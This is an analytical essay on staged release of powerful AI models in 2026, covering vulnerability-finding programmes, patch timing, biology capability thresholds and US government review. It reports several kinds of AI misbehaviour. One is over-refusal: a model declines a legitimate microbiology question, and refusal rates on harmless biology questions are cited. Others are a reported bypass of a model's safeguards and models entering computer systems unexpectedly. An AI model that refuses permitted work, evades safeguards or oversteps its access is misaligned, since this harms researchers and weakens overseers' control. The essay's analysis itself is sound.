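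The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That would put the share fixed at about 4%.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the two totals count different things. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed".

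The difference is especially large for recent months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 15 new fixes between early September and early November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quoted a dashboard total of 421 patched flaws in September, so the dashboard's count rose by 208, to 629, over roughly the same period. VulnCheck has also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. An entry doesn't prove that a fix exists, but one usually follows. The dashboard's total is therefore probably closer to the truth, though it is still low.

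VulnCheck also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so these entries mainly show that Anthropic recorded the same flaws more than once. The 18 flaws Garrity found that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better support for his worry about delay.

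The ledger has larger gaps than these. It does not cover the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, and most of the verified flaws are in those products. It also omits the name of the affected project and the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, noted that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 entries about two months after announcing the programme. This secrecy protects users from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the entries.

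Neither the ledger nor the dashboard shows how many users have installed the fixes. A flaw can remain open on most affected machines after a patch is released.

### Checking moves to the maintainers

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and Anthropic reports that 94.2% of these were real. That rate includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. It doesn't cover the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without this review, which were nearly two thirds of all those reported.

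The maintainers of curl, the library in which Mythos Preview had earlier found little, received 45 reports. VulnCheck could follow 34 of them, of which the maintainers had assessed 25. They decided that 19 of those, about three quarters, were not vulnerabilities and that the other six were low-severity ones. Heavily tested code like curl's probably produces more false alarms than most, but volunteers still had to read every report. According to Cornelißen, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws on 26 October because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

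Claude's severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Among findings rated by both, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. Because Claude rates so many findings this severely, maintainers can't use its ratings to decide what to fix first.

Some of this shift is voluntary. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free scanning service for projects that want reports immediately and are willing to do the checking themselves. Anthropic intends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many overloaded projects.

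### More flaws and faster attacks

Project Glasswing is a small part of a surge in reported software flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVE entries by 9 November, nearly twice the recent annual total. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks put that total at just over 48,000 in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Flaws credited to Anthropic make up about 0.5% of the new entries. Microsoft, which searches its own products, broke its record for security fixes three months in a row and issued more than 1,400 in October.

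Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that the share of these flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would still grow with the total, from about 670 out of 48,000 to about 1,300 out of 93,450.

VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence against the danger that Anthropic described in April. It is too early to tell, because Project Glasswing was only 216 days old when VulnCheck published its review. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The low number could also mean that users installed the fixes in time.

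Other measurements show much faster attacks. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit between July and September, and the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In Heaton's data, only 23% of flaws entered the catalogue within a week of publication, and 47% took more than a year.

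Rapid7 looked at newly exploited, serious flaws, while Heaton's sample includes many old ones, and the date of confirmation may be long after the first attack. Together, the two samples suggest that attackers quickly exploit the new flaws they find most useful and keep returning to old ones that users never patched. An update that arrives months late can therefore still prevent an attack.

Rapid7 found that AI was an operational part of the attacks in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. Christiaan Beek, who heads its intelligence work, says the surge in flaws being found has not yet led to a similar surge in flaws being exploited. If he is right, defenders still have some time after the preview period, although nobody knows how much.

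### How much fits into the window

The effect of a defensive window depends on how quickly users install fixes. If the share of unpatched machines halves every *h* days, the share still unpatched after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). With a half-life of 60 days, 78% of machines would still be unpatched after 21 days and 48% after 63 days.

Sixty days is an assumption. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports measured median patch times of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for others. Moody's, a credit rating agency, does not break these figures down by type of system, though patch times vary a lot between types. Browsers usually update themselves, while a company may test a server update for weeks and a factory may wait for its next planned shutdown. The table therefore adds two assumed half-lives, a week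 for a browser and a year for industrial equipment. The measured medians are a reasonable stand-in for servers.

| Half-life | Unpatched after 21 days | After 63 days | After 143 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (assumed, browser) | 13% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 60 days (assumed) | 78% | 48% | 19% |
| 87 days (measured, exploited flaws) | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| 107 days (measured, other flaws) | 87% | 66% | 40% |
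| 365 days (assumed, industrial equipment) | 96% | 89% | 76% |

Each column matches a gap in 2026. Opus 5.5 caught up with Mythos 5.1 after 21 days, Fable 5 followed Mythos Preview after 63 days, and the weights of GLM-5.3 were due after 143 days. If Fable 5's safeguards held and no rival offered the same capability without safeguards, 143 days is the better estimate of how long defenders had.

The table is too optimistic in one respect, because it is based on a fix being available on the first day. If finding, checking and reporting a flaw takes two weeks and writing the patch takes two more, a 63-day window leaves only 35 days for installation. With the 87-day half-life, 76% of machines would still be unpatched when the window closes. Reducing that share to 10% would take a window of about 317 days, or 51 days for the self-updating browser.

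These figures are rough. Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so organisations may have become faster since then. Patching also tends to slow over time, because the last machines are often ones that nobody looks after, so a constant half-life probably makes the later figures too low. But no plausible correction would bring most servers below 10% in 63 days, because their half-life would have to fall to about 11 days.

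Defenders can do better by prioritising some flaws over others. Microsoft's Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Of Rapid7's 43 flaws, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user. An organisation that can install only some updates during a window should first fix flaws like these on systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

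### Who benefits from the head start?

Boehm argues that giving a capability to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", and that defenders catch up only when all of them can use it on their own systems. The choice of partners also favours large companies, which already have security teams.

The argument for giving a small number of organisations early access is that they maintain the software almost everyone uses. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a dentist's office with no security staff gets the fix without applying for early access itself. This argument is stronger for browsers, operating systems and cloud services than for a hospital's own software, which no partner maintains, or equipment that needs an engineer on site to update it. Healthcare and water companies were better represented among the partners only from June.

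Another objection is that patches show attackers where to look. According to The Hacker News, Mythos Preview turned published Linux fixes into working exploits in under a day each, for at most a few thousand dollars. GLM-5.3 has since done the same for Firefox. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 87 days, about 95% would still be unpatched a week after disclosure. A large batch of fixes could therefore make organisations that patch slowly less safe for a few months, even though it makes the software safer in the long run.

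Withholding the patches would be worse than releasing them if attackers were about to find the same flaws themselves, as Anthropic expected. The best response is to shorten the time users are exposed, which maintainers can do by making updates automatic. Companies can also limit the damage from late patches by requiring a second login step and keeping detailed logs.

The objection that defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them is harder to answer. A flaw doesn't become more dangerous when a defender finds it, as long as the finding stays secret. But a list of thousands of unfixed flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it, and checking false alarms takes time away from real repairs.

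Better checking would help. Cornelißen's own project used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this to checking each finding and attaching proof before reporting it. The 15 projects received an average of eight reports each, about the same as Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project can't explain the difference in fix rates. His choice of projects might explain it, and he could only work this carefully on a small scale.

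Some benefits last beyond the early-access period. Anthropic has given qualifying security teams the tools that partners developed for searching code and sorting the results, and Cisco has published the design of a similar system. Both work with generally available models, so organisations that never had Mythos Preview can use them. Many partners also run the model on new code before releasing it. A flaw they catch at that stage never reaches users, so nobody has to report it, publish a patch or install an update.

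## Is biology different from cybersecurity?

Biology differs from cybersecurity mainly because defenders need far more time. A maintainer can often repair a software flaw within weeks, but a new vaccine takes most of a year at best and can't be distributed like a software update. In 2026, biological skills nevertheless returned in general-purpose models about as quickly as hacking skills, because the same models have both.

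### What could defenders do with a delay?

Scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna injected its first trial volunteer about nine weeks later, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were also nine weeks (63 days) apart, which is enough time to reach the first injection but not authorisation. Drugs usually take much longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the average time from finding a drug's target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years.

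Vaccine developers in 2020 also knew which virus they were fighting, whereas during a defensive window nobody knows which threat will come, if any. Mythos Preview could give Mozilla a list of flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla could fix them. A similar list for the human body would be dangerous to write down, and there is no maintainer who could fix the weaknesses on it.

A delay is therefore most useful for defences that work against many threats. Hospitals can sequence patients' samples to spot an unfamiliar infection early, and governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences. This screening is the closest thing to a software patch, since one update covers all of a company's customers. However, a buyer can still go to a company that doesn't screen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists DNA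 screening and federal rules on risky research among the gaps in US protection.

Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that gets past screening. Mythos 5's designs got past at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic treats success on all ten as a low level of concern. Screening companies could use early access to such a model to find gaps in their screening first, much as software companies did with their software in Project Glasswing.

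Attackers are slower in biology too. An exploit does damage as soon as it runs, while a biological plan still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so the authorities have more chances to intervene.

### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies were tightening biological safeguards a year before Mythos Preview. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, a High capability rating in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies still sold these models to the public.

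Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic harm. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

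Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it fell just short of CB-2. The best evidence for the higher rating came from a planning exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

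Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise does not show how big that advantage is without it. Six teams are also too few to rule out luck.

Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 because it rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a user's plan but carried out the plan anyway. Anthropic still expected it to speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon.

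That last finding might have mattered more under the earlier definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the policy, that definition focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model can help such a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, so the new definition looks harder to meet, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

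In September, Anthropic also placed Opus 5.5 in CB-1 only. Its biology results differed only modestly from those of the restricted Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A general model's underlying capability in biology had therefore roughly caught up with a restricted model's in 21 days, as it had in hacking.

### Wider and narrower safeguards

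Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it blocked much more in June because it had grown concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

A classifier can't easily separate dangerous biology research from medical research. Anthropic points out that live vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying toxic parts of snake venom. The company blocked almost all biology at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

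| Date in 2026 | Model | Rating | Biology for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | CB-1, near CB-2 | Most requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | CB-1 | Rules similar to Opus 4.8's |
| 7 August | Fable 5, updated | Unchanged | About 85% fewer fallbacks, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still blocked |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | The same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1 |
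| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1 | The same protections as Opus 5 |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have the same CB-1 rating but very different rules, so the rating alone does not determine what a user can ask. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* justifies Opus 5's looser rules by the model's limits in long, autonomous research, where the company expects the greatest biological risk. Opus 5.5 was close to Mythos 5.1 in biology, so it got the wider safeguards. These decisions seem sensible, but outsiders can't predict them from the published thresholds.

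Fable 5's fallback for biology also became stronger in July, when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 at working out molecular structures and 7.7 points higher at predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. The biology capability available through Fable 5 therefore rose, even though the model and its classifier had not changed.

### The gene-therapy virus test

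The clearest case of a general model matching specialist tools involves adeno-associated viruses, or AAVs. These viruses do not cause disease, and doctors use them to carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished, slightly modified variants of the virus's outer shell. The models had to estimate how likely each variant was to still assemble properly.

Anthropic scored the answers by the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen working shell higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For comparison, Anthropic used ESM-2, a specialist model trained on protein sequences.

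Mythos 5 beat ESM-2 using only its own reasoning, and had the highest median score in every version of the test. In some versions, the models could train their own tool on public data, which included data from a different type of AAV. Several earlier Claude models did worse in those versions than by reasoning alone, while Mythos 5 did about as well. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

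The design has two strengths. The variants were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and each model made eight attempts under each set of conditions. But ESM-2 dates from 2022, and Anthropic used it in a simple way. A specialist might have done better by adapting it to AAVs or choosing a newer tool. The test also had no human comparison, and shell assembly is the simplest trait of the virus to predict. The test provides little evidence about whether a model could design a working virus, let alone a dangerous one.

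The result is also less specific to restricted models than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat ESM-2, and Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-range model that was on general release before Mythos Preview. By this measure there was no lag, because the public already had a model with this capability.

General models have also done well at designing proteins. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, which was on general release, and Mythos Preview designed working binders (small proteins that attach to a chosen target) for 14 of 15 targets.

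### Restricted specialist models

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, on 16 April 2026. At first it was open only to approved business customers in the United States. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. On 11 September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* notes that buying a subscription alone does not give access.

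GPT-Rosalind's advantage over general models is modest. It beat GPT-5.4 on only 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, so the public got part of what makes the specialist model useful.

Dyno also tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared it with 57 scores from human experts. The model had to predict a property of each sequence and then design new sequences that scored well. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts for prediction and around the 84th for design. Taking the best of ten inflates these ranks. If ten randomly chosen experts each made one submission, the best would rank at about the 91st percentile on average (10/11).

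Mythos 5 took what appears to be the same test in June. Its average over eight attempts beat the 90th percentile for prediction and the 75th for design. An average is a stricter measure than the best of ten, so this general model probably at least matched GPT-Rosalind within 54 days. Ordinary users did not benefit, because Fable 5 sent most such requests to a weaker model.

AlphaFold 3 shows how quickly others can copy a specialist model. Google DeepMind announced the model, which predicts the shapes that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules, in May 2024. Scientists could use it only for non-commercial work, through a website with daily limits. The reasons for these restrictions were largely commercial, since DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the model to develop drugs.

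In September 2024 the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a downloadable model with accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. MIT researchers released Boltz-1 in November, which companies could also use freely. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code the same month and offered academics the weights on request. The lag was about four months in both underlying and available capability. DeepMind had described its method in detail, which helped others reproduce it.

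The Arc Institute and its partners restricted the training data of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model released in February 2025, rather than who could use it. They left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so the model did poorly on those viruses. Later that year, Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The new version predicted unfamiliar human viruses better than the original. It also identified variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Anyone with the missing data and enough skill could therefore start to restore the lost ability.

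### Do models help people in the laboratory?

High test scores don't prove that a model helps anyone make anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured the effect of underlying capability.

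Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

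This null result rules out a very large effect but not a doubling. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. The researchers would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI improved success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, again with wide uncertainty.

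Gains are much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (This is about a 3.4-fold increase; the study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio.) The exception was a set of long virology tasks, where novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582. AI therefore helped novices answer short questions and write code, but not plan a long project.

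Anthropic also found problems with long plans in its trials of Mythos 5. Five teams of three used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

These results are reassuring about novices in 2025, but we can infer much less from them about trained scientists using newer models. Anthropic's chemistry and biology testers got more out of Mythos 5 the more expertise they had. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support the development of biological weapons. Gounder counts five such cases and notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily. These scientists already have the laboratory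 skills that the novices lacked. Their use of Claude shows that a safety case based only on novices is incomplete, though it doesn't prove that Claude helped them much.

### The cost to researchers

The scientists most affected by the safeguards include people working on defence. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about removing human material from patients' samples so that doctors can sequence the remaining microbes, which can help identify an unknown infection. Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and an expert scored its answer at 75%. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85%, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

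This one question, marked by one expert, shows that the block kept a researcher from using Opus 5.5 but prevented nothing else, since equally good answers were available elsewhere. It isn't enough to rank these models, or to show that open-weight models can match Mythos 5 on the long research projects that worry Anthropic most.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measures refusals more systematically, with 542 questions that experts have sorted by risk. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57% in early November. That is a large improvement, but it still left 43% unanswered. Some of these questions are deliberately close to the boundary with harmful ones, so everyday users probably see fewer refusals.

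The first security teams had Mythos Preview by April, but biologists got trusted access later. In June, Anthropic planned to let a small number of biologists use Fable 5 without the biology safeguards. In August, however, *Claude accelerates protein design* said that life-science research was still blocked in Anthropic's most capable model and that an access programme was one of the company's highest priorities. Anthropic has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. So for at least four months after Mythos Preview, most biologists had no head start over attackers, because they were waiting for access themselves.

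### Comparing the two fields

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in underlying capability | 63 days after Mythos Preview, 21 days after Mythos 5.1 | About the same, and none on the AAV test |
| Lag in available capability | 108 days at most for finding flaws, over 216 for building exploits | None for Opus 5's level of help, over 216 days for Mythos-level research |
| Measuring the skill | A program can check whether an exploit works | Mostly expert opinion and computer tests, as laboratory trials take months |
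| Use of a two-month delay | Fixing important, self-updating software | Testing DNA screening, but not developing a vaccine |
| Who bears the false alarms | Penetration testers and some programmers | Most professional biologists using the top models |

The difference in measurement affects how cautious a company should be. Anthropic can count Mythos 5.1's 245 working Firefox exploits, but its CB-2 decisions depend on a few experts' opinions of a model's judgement. Errors are also harder to correct in biology. A company that underestimates a model's hacking ability can tighten the classifier while maintainers repair the flaws that attackers used, but tightening the classifier will not stop an epidemic that a biological weapon has already started. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms in biology, at least for the riskiest subjects.

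It is a weaker reason for blocking work that other models already do well, since blocking that work also hinders the people developing tests, treatments and vaccines. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up in biology, as AISI estimated for hacking, safeguards on the leading models will delay access to these capabilities for less time than even the COVID-19 vaccines took to develop. Nobody has measured that lag for the most dangerous biological skills, so companies can't know how much time their safeguards give the scientists who are waiting for access.

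## What can government review add?

A government can hold back several companies' models at once, which no AI company can do. The US government did so for five days in the summer of 2026. At other times, it restricted one company's model while comparable ones stayed on sale. The review system it set up in June was still largely secret in the autumn.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order concerns "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold that agencies set with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so the order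 would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The Commerce Department only consults, through its standards institute, although that institute houses CAISI, which already tests commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for pre-release testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May.

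Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a compulsory licence. Some people involved had wanted compulsory review, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an influential adviser outside the White House, secured the voluntary version and the 30-day limit.

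The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". That is earlier than some reports suggest; PPC Land, for example, describes a review before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to vetted security teams on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. The government could have it from 2 August, but the security teams would still have only two months before public release. The review lets officials start protecting government systems earlier, but it gives no one else more time to prepare defences. The order also sets no minimum period for the partners' early access.

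### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished. Officials briefed companies the next day, and those companies accepted the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House kept the document private. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

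Most of the known details come from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but leaves the company less time to fix problems.

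The phrase "state-of-the-art" could exempt successors to restricted models from review. If it means the best models at the time, a general model that matches last spring's restricted one may not be reviewed because newer models are better than both. It would still give an attacker the capabilities that made the older model worth restricting.

At least one leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has gone through a voluntary review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). This is weak evidence that the review worked, since Altman was about to release the model and had good reason to be polite about the reviewers.

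Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a separate accord on internal controls and independent audits that six companies signed with the White House in late September. The accord has no legal force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. This is a different problem from customers using a model to hack.

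### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the Commerce Department placed export controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals everywhere, including its own employees. Quartz (2026) reports that the company got about 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

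On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

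According to Sobhan, the government cited national security. There is a reasonable case for acting first and investigating later, since officials can reverse a shutdown but can't take back an exploit once criminals have it. Officials had a report that someone had got past the safeguards on a model of the class Anthropic had withheld in April.

However, the bypass turned out to be minor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

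According to Anthropic, CAISI praised both the original and new versions of Fable 5's safeguards. If so, testers inside the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards whose reported failure had led the department to act. CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic's account, so outsiders can't tell what it tested or whether it had reservations.

The suspension also hurt defenders. Amazon's method concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the vetted security teams using Mythos 5 lost access to that model for at least two weeks, and partners outside the first approved group waited longer. After the models returned, the new classifier gave programmers more false alarms.

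### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6, the series that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the models that day only to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. Quartz reports that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos 5.

Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The company nevertheless accepted the preview as a short step towards a wider release.

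OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol broadly on 9 July, after technical testing and talks with the company's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The model, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, therefore reached the public 93 days after the Preview. Without the government's request, the gap would have been 80 days.

Thirteen days is enough for some kinds of repair but not others. When the number of unpatched servers halves every 87 days, about 10% of them would get an available fix in 13 days. For a browser, assuming the number of unpatched copies halves every week, 72% would get the fix in the same period.

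### One model at a time

An attacker can switch to the next best model, so withdrawing one model reduces attackers' abilities only by the difference between the two. The table shows what ordinary customers could use during the two episodes.

| Dates in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | On sale | Not yet released | On sale |
| 12 to 26 June | Suspended | Not yet released | On sale |
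| 26 June to 1 July | Suspended | Vetted partners only | On sale |
| 1 to 9 July | On sale | Vetted partners only | On sale |
| From 9 July | On sale | On sale | On sale |

GPT-5.5 performed as well as Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, so the suspension did nothing to stop an attacker willing to switch to GPT-5.5. The suspension would have mattered much more if someone had found a universal jailbreak, because Fable 5's underlying ability to build exploits was well beyond GPT-5.5's and attackers had no public substitute for it.

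From 1 to 9 July, Fable 5 was back on sale while the government still restricted GPT-5.6, a model it considered equal to Fable 5's twin, Mythos 5. This apparent inconsistency could be justified if officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards thoroughly but not finished testing OpenAI's. Outsiders can't know whether the government compared the safeguards unless it publishes its reasons.

For five days from 26 June, the government kept both companies' newest models from ordinary customers. Anthropic lacked this coordination in April, when it could do nothing about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. The restriction worked because both companies were American and kept their models on servers they controlled.

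Neither condition holds for GLM-5.3, whose weights were due about 50 days after GPT-5.6's broad release. The White House framework excludes open models, and Axios reports that it expressly places no restrictions on them after release. Restricting a model at that point would be hopeless. But a review before release could still persuade an American developer to delay, and excluding open models gives up that chance.

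RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warns that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs. American developers are unlikely to lose many sales over a two-week delay, but they might over unpredictable shutdowns. A foreign hospital that lost access to Fable 5 with 90 minutes' notice has reason to prefer a model that the US government can't shut off.

### Is the review voluntary?

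Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

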